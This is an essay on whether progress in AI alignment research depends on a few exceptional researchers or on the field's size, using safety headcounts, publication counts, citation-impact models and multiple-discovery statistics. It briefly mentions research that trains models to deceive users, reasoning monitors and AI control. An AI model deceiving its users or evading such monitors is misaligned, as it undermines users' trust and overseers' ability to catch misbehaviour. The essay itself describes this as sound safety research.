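# Does progress in alignment research depend on rare individuals or on the size of the field?

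## The question and the field it is asked about

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse of AI, model security, law and policy. A few philosophers and mathematicians started the work in the 2000s. Since about 2020, most alignment research has concerned large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and software agents, which learn from very large amounts of text.

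A common way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works fairly well while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. But *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* explains that humans will not be able to supervise models reliably once those models surpass them.

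People who fund alignment research and recruit for it disagree about where its progress comes from. Some credit a few exceptional researchers, while others credit field capacity, meaning the people, money, computing power, mentoring and shared knowledge that a research field can use. A funder who credits a few people will search for them and give them whatever they need, while a funder who credits capacity will pay for training programmes, computing power and several hundred ordinary salaries.

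### Conceptual and empirical work

Conceptual alignment research is the study of what would make a very capable AI safe. Researchers use argument and mathematics, often to study systems that do not exist yet. In agent foundations, the oldest technical branch, they try to understand, before anyone builds an idealised agent, how it would reason and choose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned to this work in 2013.

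Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. They might train a small model to deceive its users and then test which methods detect the deception. They might also look for the internal features that drive a network's answers, which is called interpretability, or test whether a program that monitors a model's written reasoning can detect misbehavior.

The field has shifted a long way from conceptual work toward technical safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) lists 323 documented events in the field's history, including foundings, papers and grants. Foundations and strategy, the category that includes most of the conceptual work, fell from 67% of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6% in 2024 to mid-2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The early percentage is based on only nine events, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

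Empirical and conceptual alignment research may need different things. Several people can divide up a set of experiments, more computing power can speed them up, and when an experiment fails, everyone involved learns that an idea was wrong. A conceptual problem often has no such test, and it may not be possible to divide it up until somebody finds the right way to state it. A person could therefore reasonably hold that empirical progress depends on the number of researchers and the computing power they have, while conceptual progress depends on a few individuals.

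### The two positions

People who think progress depends on rare individuals start from the claim that nobody yet knows what a solution to the central problem would look like. They think the field needs a new way of seeing the problem, and that new ways of seeing tend to come from one person or a very small group. Researchers who lack the ability to find one can add papers for years without bringing a solution nearer. Nate Soares of MIRI holds a similar position. He has argued that skilled alignment researchers do not "stack", because each newcomer with their own vision starts a new direction without speeding up the existing ones.

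The case for capacity also starts from the fact that nobody knows which approach will work, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that the field should try many approaches and needs many people to do so. Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace, in an essay that Ace wrote up from Woods's ideas, call for "thousands of people banging their head against this wicked problem". They add that one of the new researchers might be only a year away from the crucial insight. They therefore value a large field partly as a way to find a rare person, which brings the two camps closer together.

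### Three questions in one

People debating this question often conflate how unequal researchers' output is, how replaceable the best researchers are, and whether anyone can recognise them in advance. These can vary independently.

In a hypothetical field with ten researchers and ten open problems, Ada solves eight of the problems in a year and her nine colleagues solve the other two. Output is very unequal. But if a colleague would have solved each of Ada's eight problems two months later, the field without her would still get the same ten results, eight of them two months late.

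In a second version of the field, each of the ten researchers solves exactly one problem, so their output is equal. Each works in a specialty that nobody else has learned, and a successor would need ten years to reach the same result. Unlike in Ada's field, a prize committee would have no basis for choosing a winner, yet losing any one of the researchers would delay one problem by ten years.

The two fields differ in counterfactual delay, which is how much later a discovery would have come without the person who made it. The delay is two months for each of Ada's results and ten years for every result in the other field. Prizes and citation counts record who made a discovery first, but not how far behind the next person was. Nobody observes when a discovery would otherwise have been made, so that date can only be estimated indirectly.

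Delay is the right measure for alignment in particular because the work has a deadline. A method for supervising very capable AI is useful only if it is ready by the time such AI exists. A two-month delay will seldom determine whether the method is ready in time, but a ten-year delay easily could. A colleague who takes over Ada's problem has to stop working on another, so losing Ada also means losing the work that colleague would otherwise have done.

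Whether funders can identify rare individuals in advance also matters. Suppose one researcher in a thousand would bring a key result forward by ten years. A funder who can spot that person at the start of their career should spend heavily on them. Otherwise, the funder has to recruit and train a large part of the thousand, and so ends up with much the same budget as a funder who doesn't believe rare individuals matter.

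### How many people there are

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed public headcount of the AI safety field. In 2022 he estimated that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 full-time workers. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number at about 600, with another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Technical safety is broader than alignment because it also includes testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them against attack.

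McAleese listed 70 organisations and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of technical safety staff at each, based on its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He estimates that the UK's AI Security Institute has the most, with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40, the testing organisation METR with 31, and Google DeepMind with 30. A curve fitted to the yearly totals since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year. One commenter compared this with a separate estimate for research that makes AI more capable, and thought that field was growing by 30 to 40%.

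The organisations in the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, more than the 2022 estimate of 300, so part of the field's apparent doubling since then comes from a wider search. The figure of 386 is too high for 2022, however, because McAleese assumes that every organisation has had its present size since its founding.

The 2025 figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The list covers organisations known for safety work and misses many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do the same research under another name. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, said it had 18 technical staff, while the list gives 10. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that the broader list and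 the simpler growth assumption explained some of the revision. The company figures are especially uncertain. McAleese gives OpenAI 15 FTEs, while press reports have put its safety staff at roughly 200. The difference depends mostly on whom one counts, since a "safety" role can mean alignment research, content moderation or policy.

Newer estimates are rougher. In March, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2026, says "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI, a group that extends well beyond technical research. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people work on misalignment,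 not tens of thousands. None of these estimates comes with a published list, so McAleese's count remains the one that others can check.

Safety publications have grown much faster than the field's headcount. The table covers the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Because these conferences grew from 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025, the table also gives the share of accepted papers that are about safety.

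| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

A language model sorted these papers by title and abstract, and the border between safety and neighbouring topics such as fairness or factual accuracy is vague. The counts also leave out blog posts, preprints and workshop papers, where much alignment work appears. Even so, a fifteenfold rise between 2022 and 2025 is far too large to come from a doubled workforce. Most of the rise comes from outside the dedicated safety organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. The field's capacity therefore increasingly includes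 machine-learning researchers who are not counted in any safety headcount.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of close to 4,000 papers. It judges that many of them, probably most, are not substantive, and attributes this to academic incentives to publish. This is one reader's impression, but it is a reason to be wary of measuring progress by the number of papers.

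Whether 600 people is a lot depends on the comparison. A comment under McAleese's post lists the Apollo programme at about 400,000 full-time equivalents, the Human Genome Project at around 3,000 researchers, and the law of universal gravitation at one person, Isaac Newton. ChatGPT supplied the figures, so they are approximate. Choosing among these comparisons already takes a side on the question, because Apollo's engineers were applying physics that Newton had worked out.

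### Who works on alignment directly

On 12 June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA*, a short post which said that almost nobody in AI safety was working on alignment, by which they meant the alignment of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a theoretical programme of Paul Christiano's; probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before; and some scattered people at universities or working independently. They later added parts of Google DeepMind. They wrote that most of the community tests models for dangerous capabilities, assesses risks, studies how misalignment arises, works on policy, or develops control (ways of using an AI safely even if it is misaligned). Neither of them works on alignment, and they took no position on whether this division of labour was a mistake.

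One respondent estimated that a few hundred people were doing "direct alignment work", counting research on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, how training generalises to new situations, interpretability, and testing models for bad behaviour. The respondent expected many of the resulting techniques to stay important as AI grows more powerful, but agreed that methods meant to work at any level of capability had attracted much less investment than incremental ones and deserved more. Nguyen and Barnett conceded that their original title had been needlessly provocative and narrowed it to direct work on superintelligent alignment.

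The numbers differ because the two sides disagree about how much researchers can learn from experiments on today's models. Some commenters argued that these experiments favour techniques that work only because the model is weak. One added that researchers cannot rely on trial and error with superintelligence, since the first serious error could be fatal. Another reader thought it might be enough to align the earliest superintelligent systems, a much easier task, if those systems then had time to work out how to align their successors.

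The thread then turned to the history of science. One participant claimed that every major science since the 18th century had grown out of trial and error guided by partial understanding, with theory usually coming later. Another answered with general relativity, which Einstein derived largely from principles and which astronomers and physicists have spent a century confirming. Nuclear physics partly supports both views. Physicists understood early on that a chain reaction would grow if each fission caused more than one other, but they had to measure the quantities needed to build a working reactor or bomb. Alignment may well require a similar mix of a few ideas from unusual minds and a great deal of measurement that other researchers can do.

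People are probably easier to replace in some of those parts than in others. Ten organisations in McAleese's list work mainly on interpretability, so if one researcher there had not made a finding, plenty of others could have. Agent foundations and theoretical alignment together have four active organisations and 12 FTEs. In a group that small, one decision can remove much of a research direction, as happened in 2024 when MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy.

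## How unequal scientific output is, and how much of it is due to the person

Statisticians have measured the inequality of research output for a century. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how many entries each author whose surname began with A or B had in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916. He did the same with a table of outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900, without the surname limit. In both counts, the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

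If the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², the share with a single paper is 1 divided by the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. That sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, so 61% of authors have one paper. Another 15% have two, 7% have three, and about 6% have ten or more.

Lotka's actual counts came close to this. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, reexamined his data and found that 3,991 of the 6,891 chemists, or 57.9%, had one paper. The best-fitting exponent was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the 1,325 physicists. But Lotka fitted his law only to chemists with up to 30 papers, which excluded the most prolific chemists and 17% of all the papers. One of the excluded chemists, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers. Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author alone, so Abderhalden's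 total includes work he shared with others.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a stronger rule, that half of all papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) derives this rule from Lotka's law. In a field of 600 people, McAleese's figure for technical AI safety, about 25 would write half the papers. The rule does not hold for Lotka's own data on 6,891 chemists, where the 83 most prolific (the square root of the total) wrote at most 28% of the 22,934 papers. Chemists with more than 30 papers wrote only 3,818 between them, and any others among the 83 wrote no more than 30 each.

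*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina, 2019) examined 9,734 AI papers from 2008 to 2017 and found that Lotka's inverse-square law held. It also lists fields where the law fails. In computer science, one study found that an exponent of 3 fitted best, while a later study of a larger collection of journals found Lotka's exponent of 2. With an exponent of 3, 83% of authors have only one paper, so the choice of journals can change the apparent inequality a good deal. Many one-paper authors are students who left research soon after, and their low counts reflect short careers as much as low ability.

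### How small advantages multiply

Some researchers publish ten times as much as the average researcher. In 1957 William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, explained how output could be so much more unequal than the abilities behind it. He had collected publication and patent counts from Bell Laboratories and other research institutions, and found that they followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. Most values in such a distribution are low and a few are very high.

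Shockley's explanation was that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. The ecologist Brian McGill, in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, lists all eight:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. knowing when to stop and write up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. submitting the paper
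8. persisting with the changes a journal asks for

If a researcher's output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each of eight hurdles, small advantages compound. Someone 10% better than average at every hurdle publishes about 2.1 times as much as an average colleague (1.1⁸). Someone 25% better publishes about 6 times as much, and someone 50% better, which was Shockley's example, about 26 times as much. The distribution of output is lognormal because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve.

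A weakness compounds in the same way. A researcher who is 10% better than average at seven steps but half as good as average at the eighth ends up slightly below average overall. One reader of McGill's essay pointed out that a collaborator can take over the weak step. In that case, some of the gap between high and low producers comes from a shortage of the right colleagues, and a field could narrow it by hiring editors, engineers and research managers.

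McGill notes that a lognormal distribution can also come from positive feedback, which Shockley did not consider. A researcher whose first papers do well gets a better post, more money and better students, which help with the next papers. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. If each year's success adds a random percentage to what a person already has, output will become lognormal even among people of equal ability. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, sort distributions of individual output into four shapes and tie each to one kind of mechanism, the lognormal to "proportionate differentiation". Growth in proportion to either ability or resources would fit that description, so the shape of the curve does not show which of them produced it.

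### Separating the person from luck

Paper counts also leave out how much each paper mattered. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years, and tried to estimate how much of that impact was due to the scientist and how much to chance. They started with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals. Their main results come from the 2,887 who had careers of at least 20 years, had published at least ten papers, and had no gap longer than five years between papers.

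In the Q-factor model, a paper's impact is Q × p. Q is a personal multiplier that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p is the potential of the project, which every scientist draws at random from the same distribution. A paper with very high impact usually needs both a high Q and a lucky draw of p, but any scientist can write a paper that few people cite.

Sinatra and colleagues estimate a person's Q by averaging the logarithms of their papers' citation counts, subtracting the average logarithm of p for the whole field, and converting the result back from logarithms. In physics, this amounts to dividing the person's typical citation count by about 2.5. A high Q requires many well-cited papers, because one highly cited paper raises the average logarithm only slightly. For example, a physicist with 20 papers cited 20 times each has a Q of 8. If one of those papers had 2,000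 citations instead, the physicist's total would rise almost sixfold, from 400 to 2,380, but Q would rise only to 10.

Sinatra and colleagues compared the Q-model with a random model, in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write and every paper draws its impact from the same pool. The random model did not reproduce how the citations of a physicist's best paper rise with the number of papers they write. It also could not explain why physicists with a very successful best paper tend to have other well-cited papers. The Q-model fitted both patterns closely.

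In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Mikhail Simkin (2021), an electrical engineer, shows that Sinatra and colleagues averaged in the wrong direction when they drew the random model's curve for the second comparison. When he drew it correctly for his own simulated careers, the Q-model still fitted better, but by much less.

In the fitted model, the variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for p (luck) and 0.21 for Q (the person), so luck accounts for 82% of the variation between single papers. On projects of equal potential, a physicist at the threshold of the top 1% for Q gets 2.9 times the citations of the median physicist. A project at the threshold of the top 1% for p gets 9.4 times the citations of the median project.

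Over a career, most of this luck averages out. Among physicists who each write 30 papers, chance adds a variance of only 0.93/30, or 0.03, to their average log citation count per paper. The person, as measured by Q, then accounts for 87% of the variation in that average, compared with less than a fifth of the variation between single papers.

Alignment researchers hope for a few very important results, so the top of the distribution matters more to them than the average. Only 5% of the physicists ever wrote a paper that reached 200 citations in ten years. With the fitted values, each paper by the median physicist has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of reaching that number. For someone at the threshold of the top 1% for Q, the chance is about 1 in 150, nearly 40 times as high. But the other 99% of physicists would still write more than three quarters of these papers, because there are so many more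 of them. The top 1% would write nearly half of the papers that reach 1,000 citations. If the model holds for papers that highly cited, a field depends more on its best people when it needs more exceptional results.

Sinatra and colleagues studied only scientists whose careers had lasted at least 20 years. This excludes people who left earlier, many of whom probably had a low Q. The spread of Q among everyone who starts a research career may therefore be wider.

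Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the model to 28 kinds of career, including film directors, pop musicians, book authors and 14 scientific disciplines. Luck accounted for more of the variance than Q in all of them, from 51% for classical and hip-hop musicians to 56% for space scientists. Theoretical computer science, at 52%, was among the disciplines with the lowest shares.

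Janosov and colleagues used the same basic equation as the earlier work and had one co-author in common with it, but they put luck's share of a physics paper's impact at 54%, far below the earlier 82%. They drew their physicists from a much broader database, required only ten papers from each, and rescaled the citation counts before fitting the model. Luck's share in physics is therefore somewhere between a half and four fifths, and depends on whom one counts as a physicist.

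### When the best work comes

Among the same physicists, Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish, from first to last. If someone writes 50 papers, each has a 2% chance of being the most cited. Scientists can therefore do their best work early or late in their careers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

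Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers and left the publication dates alone. The most-cited papers came at the same ages as before. Scientists have their biggest successes in the years when they publish most, and there was no sign that a paper written at 30 had better odds of becoming the most cited than one written at 55.

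Q was also fairly stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q changed no more between the first and second halves of their output than chance would produce. People who wrote well-cited papers early mostly continued to do so. This evidence covers only people who kept publishing, and it is much harder to predict who will excel before they have a record.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a later study with three of the same researchers, found a pattern within careers that a constant Q misses. Among 20,040 scientists, a scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. Good papers therefore come in clusters, which can start at any point in a career.

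Liu and colleagues explained the clusters with a model in which a person works at a normal level, rises to a higher one for a while, and then falls back. About 90% of the scientists had at least one such hot streak, and 68% of those had only one. A streak typically lasted about 3.7 years. Scientists did not publish more papers during a streak, but those papers were cited more. Scientists with a higher normal level also reached a higher level during their streak.

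Anyone who judges a researcher by a recent run of successes may therefore be looking at a temporary peak. The streak might not even be due to the person. One explanation Liu and colleagues consider is that a researcher comes across a groundbreaking idea and gets several papers out of it. Another researcher who had found the same idea might have had the same streak.

### Ability, popularity and reputation

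All of these results rest on citations or some other count of popularity. Janosov and colleagues scored film directors by how many IMDb users had rated their films. Christopher Nolan, who made *Inception*, had the highest Q, at 1,719. Michael Curtiz, who made *Casablanca*, had a Q of 4.8, and the researchers present him as having had one lucky hit. But Curtiz also directed *The Adventures of Robin Hood* and *Mildred Pierce*, which critics and audiences admired at the time. His low score seems to reflect which films people were watching and rating online in 2017.

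In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, Simkin (2020) takes this objection further, using figures from the supplement to Janosov and colleagues' paper. The number of ratings a book receives has a correlation of 0.02 with its average rating. For films, the correlation between the number of ratings and critics' scores is 0.15. He concluded that a high Q reflects skill at marketing more than skill at making good work.

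The evidence for Q is stronger in science than in films or books. Simkin first estimated the correlation between Q and winning a Nobel Prize at only 0.19, but revised it to 0.65 in *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021). He assumed that the 25 Nobel laureates in Sinatra and colleagues' sample were the 25 best physicists in it, and calculated the correlation that would make their Q rankings most probable. Five of the laureates were in the top 25 for Q, and the lowest ranked below 700th.

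A correlation of 0.65 means that Q and the prize committee's judgment share about 42% of their variance. Prize committees also notice fame, which could raise the correlation regardless of merit. The connection is weaker in mathematics, where Simkin estimated a correlation of 0.47 between a broader citation score and the Abel Prize. Only 6 of the 22 Abel laureates were on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on it. Citations are probably a poor measure of who has contributed most to conceptual alignment research, which is closer to mathematics than to experimental physics and often appears in blog posts.

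Simkin also questioned whether explaining the citation data requires a personal ability factor. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* he simulated 1,000 scientists of equal ability who each published 25 papers. Their colleagues cited these papers at random at first, then mostly copied citations from one another, more readily when the cited author already had many citations. One citation in ten was a self-citation. After 20 rounds, representing ten years, a few scientists had far more than their share of highly cited papers. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If impact were purely random, the chance of this would be about 0.2%.

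Simkin's earlier work on misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggested that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A made-up reference in a publisher's formatting template also received 400 citations because authors forgot to delete it.

However, his simulation cannot show how a career develops, because all 25 of a scientist's papers appear at the start. If citations came mainly from a growing reputation, a scientist's later papers should do better than the earlier ones, and Q should rise with age. In the physics data, Q mostly stayed flat. This counts against an advantage that keeps growing throughout a career, but it does not rule out one that a scientist acquires at the start, for example by studying at a famous department, and then keeps.

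Sinatra accepts this point, explaining in Northeastern University's *New study* that Q measures how the scientific community sees a person's output and may reflect where they studied and worked, or their gender. Early success may also help people stay in science. Sinatra and colleagues found that physicists whose first ten papers had more impact tended to have longer careers, though the effect was slight.

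Citation records alone cannot separate ability from early advantage, because both can last a lifetime. Economists have looked for sudden changes in a field's people or resources, such as the deaths of leading scientists. Until such evidence is available, it is safest to treat Q as an upper limit on how much of a scientist's success is due to ability, because Q also includes everything else that stays with a person.

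### Whether breakthroughs rest on ordinary work

Even if impact is very unequally distributed, the top scientists may still depend on the rest. In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset argued that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists later named this the Ortega hypothesis. It is the strongest historical version of the argument that progress depends on the size of the field, because it implies that the best scientists need the work of many others.

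In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis, the idea that science advances largely through the work of many ordinary scientists, by looking at whose work physicists cite. Physicists of all ranks mostly cited a small group of eminent colleagues, and the Coles suggested that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann and two colleagues ran a similar test on several broad fields of science. Compared with moderately cited papers, highly cited papers drew more on earlier highly cited papers, which also went against the hypothesis.

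Both tests assume that scientists cite the work they depend on. A physicist who uses a reliable detector seldom cites everyone who calibrated it, and a researcher who avoids a dead end because a colleague tried it first may have no paper to cite. Citations also favour people who bring many small results together, because one citation to a famous review can replace 40 citations to the papers behind it. Copying references from other papers further raises the counts of authors who are already well known. The Coles and Bornmann showed that scientists credit very few people, but this is weaker evidence about how many people they depend on.

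The hypothesis probably fits empirical alignment research better than conceptual work, because an interpretability experiment may depend on software, data and computing systems that dozens of engineers maintain.

### How far the best AI researchers may exceed the median

Theoretical computer science is the closest to AI research of the disciplines that Janosov and colleagues studied. The table shows how many times the median person's citations a researcher would get for a project of equal potential, calculated from the spread of Q in each dataset.

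| Position in the field by Q | Physics, Sinatra and colleagues | Physics, Janosov and colleagues | Theoretical computer science, Janosov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Top 1% | 2.9 times | 4.2 times | 4.6 times |
| Top 0.1% | 4.1 times | 6.8 times | 7.5 times |

Each figure is for a person at the threshold of the group, so the group's average is somewhat higher. The multiples are per paper, and people with a high Q also tend to write more papers. In the first set of physicists, higher Q and more papers together give the most successful tenth about a third of all citations, or between four and five times as many per person as everyone else.

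This is close to the claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations as the other 90%, which 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) gives as an example of a figure people often quote. The figure is plausible if it compares citations per person. If it compares the two groups' totals, the top tenth would have 83% of all citations, far more than these data support. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the review with Max Daniel, thinks that differences in performance can be very important but that people often oversell them.

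Going by the table, a field of 600 would have about six people whose typical paper has at least 4.6 times the impact of the median researcher's. They would be well worth finding, but on this measure their combined impact would not exceed that of the other 594. The estimate is less reliable for AI because its data end in 2017, before large language models took over the field, and include only people who wrote at least ten papers. Shockley's multiplication gives much larger gaps, such as 26 times as many papers for someone 50% better at every step, but it counts only finished papers, and a researcher can finish many without choosing an important problem.

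## How often someone else would have made the same discovery

A field may depend little on its most productive researchers if their colleagues would soon have made the same discoveries. The oldest evidence on this is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. A discovery that only one person or group makes is called a singleton.

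### The argument for inevitability

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, taken from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and several other subjects (*The physicists philosophy of physics*, 2024). According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor.

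The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, with a list of 264 cases. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. Merton thought most singletons arise because once one scientist publishes, others who were close to the same result stop working on it, and historians find only one discoverer. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, Merton pointed to how much scientists worry about priority, which they would have little reason to do if nobody else were close to the same discovery.

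Darwin had worked out natural selection years before Wallace sent him a manuscript with the same theory in 1858. If Darwin had published in the 1840s, Wallace would probably have read the theory instead of inventing it, and natural selection would now look like a discovery only one person made.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody can therefore tell how many scientists, and of what ability, must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely within a given time. If funders regard duplication as waste and pay only one group to work on a hard problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable". Merton added that a second discovery can be useful, because scientists often overlook a published result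 until somebody finds it again.

Merton's account of genius does not exactly fit either of the two positions on alignment. He thought that other people would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. He therefore considered one genius equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists of varying degrees of talent". His evidence was that the greatest scientists made many discoveries that others also made independently, and that these others differed from one discovery to the next.

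On this account, a great scientist can be very hard to replace even if other researchers could have made each of the scientist's discoveries. The same was true of Ada, the hypothetical researcher whose colleagues could have solved her problems soon after she did, but only by putting off their own.

### What chance alone would produce

Researchers would sometimes make the same discovery even if they made discoveries purely by luck. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, who proposed the square-root rule for papers, compared scientists to blindfolded people reaching into a tree for apples, where some grab the same apple and other apples stay on the tree. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this idea into a theory of discovery and spent a decade collecting 1,434 cases in which more than one person had independently made the same discovery.

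Suppose n researchers each have a small chance p of making a particular discovery, independently of one another. On average, they would make it μ = np times. The chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−μ) when p is small. The chance that exactly k of them make it is approximately e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!, the Poisson distribution. A share e^(−μ) of possible discoveries is therefore missed, a share μe^(−μ) is made by exactly one researcher (singletons), and the rest are made by more than one (multiples).

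If 1,000 researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a given discovery, it will be made once on average (μ = 1). They would miss 37% of the possible discoveries, make 37% once and make 26% more than once. Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, 264 would be multiples, which happens to be the number on Merton's list. The table compares these expected multiples with Merton's.

| Times made | Poisson model, μ = 1 | Merton's list |
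|---|---|---|
| Never | 368 | unknown |
| Once | 368 | not counted |
| Twice | 184 | 179 |
| 3 times | 61 | 51 |
| 4 times | 15 | 17 |
| 5 times | 3 | 6 |
| 6 times or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits the smaller multiples well. If it is roughly right, a historian could compile a long list of multiple discoveries from a period in which scientists missed more than a third of what they could have found. Such a list therefore does not prove that discoveries are inevitable.

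That conclusion would require a much higher proportion of multiples. For researchers to make 99% of possible discoveries, μ would have to be about 4.6, and 95% of the discoveries they made would then be multiples, compared with 42% when μ = 1. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton could not calculate the proportion for real science because they collected only multiples.

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that the Poisson model treats discoveries as independent, although scientists read about one another's results. They proposed a model of "negative contagion", in which each discovery makes a repeat less likely, and argued that this model fitted Simonton's data better. In their view, the number of multiples depends heavily on how quickly news of a discovery spreads.

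This objection supports Merton, because it implies that some singletons are multiples cut short. It also makes the lists less informative, since a singleton could have had a rival a month behind or no rival at all. Simonton later simulated several versions of the chance model, some of which let researchers learn of one another's successes and failures. The versions produced the same distribution of doubles, triples and larger multiples, but differed in how many discoveries nobody made.

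The independence assumption also fails because researchers who never communicate have still read the same textbooks and use the same instruments. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) points out that they will tend to reach the same results even if other lines of research would also have succeeded. Their attempts will cluster on some discoveries and neglect others.

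Merton's list shows signs of this clustering, since 11 of its discoveries were made six or more times and the model predicts at most one. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same excess of large multiples in four collections, including Merton's and Simonton's. The paper still concludes that breakthroughs are inevitable, but clustering suggests they are less so, because it means researchers miss more of the possible discoveries. If half of the possible discoveries have a μ of 1.9 and the other half 0.1, for an average of 1, researchers miss 53% of them, compared with 37% when μ is 1 for all.

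To build their own collection, Li and colleagues looked for highly cited papers that had largely replaced an earlier paper in later reference lists. If several such papers had the same earlier paper as their most-cited reference, Li and colleagues counted them as a multiple. This method works well for Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who separately showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical question. But it also counts two 1953 papers on the structure of DNA as independent, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen Franklin and Gosling's X-ray data before they built their model.

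Multiple discovery is also common in mathematics, the established science closest to conceptual alignment research. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) gives many examples, including Cook's theorem, a founding result of the theory of hard computational problems. Leonid Levin proved it independently in the Soviet Union. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) applies the Poisson model to such cases, treating each proof of a theorem as a random arrival. It assumes that mathematicians work in isolation, which was more realistic when language and the Cold War separated them.

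### How often researchers duplicate one another

To measure how often discoveries are duplicated, researchers need a sample that they did not select for duplication. The economist Matt Clancy collects several attempts to do this in *How common is independent discovery?*

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had published their results before they could. This had happened to 63% of them at least once and to 16% more than once. For 1.2% it had already happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through a project when they answered, the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%. This is consistent with the 63% figure, because a scientist with 39 projects and a 2.5% risk on each would have a 63% chance of being beaten to publication at least once.

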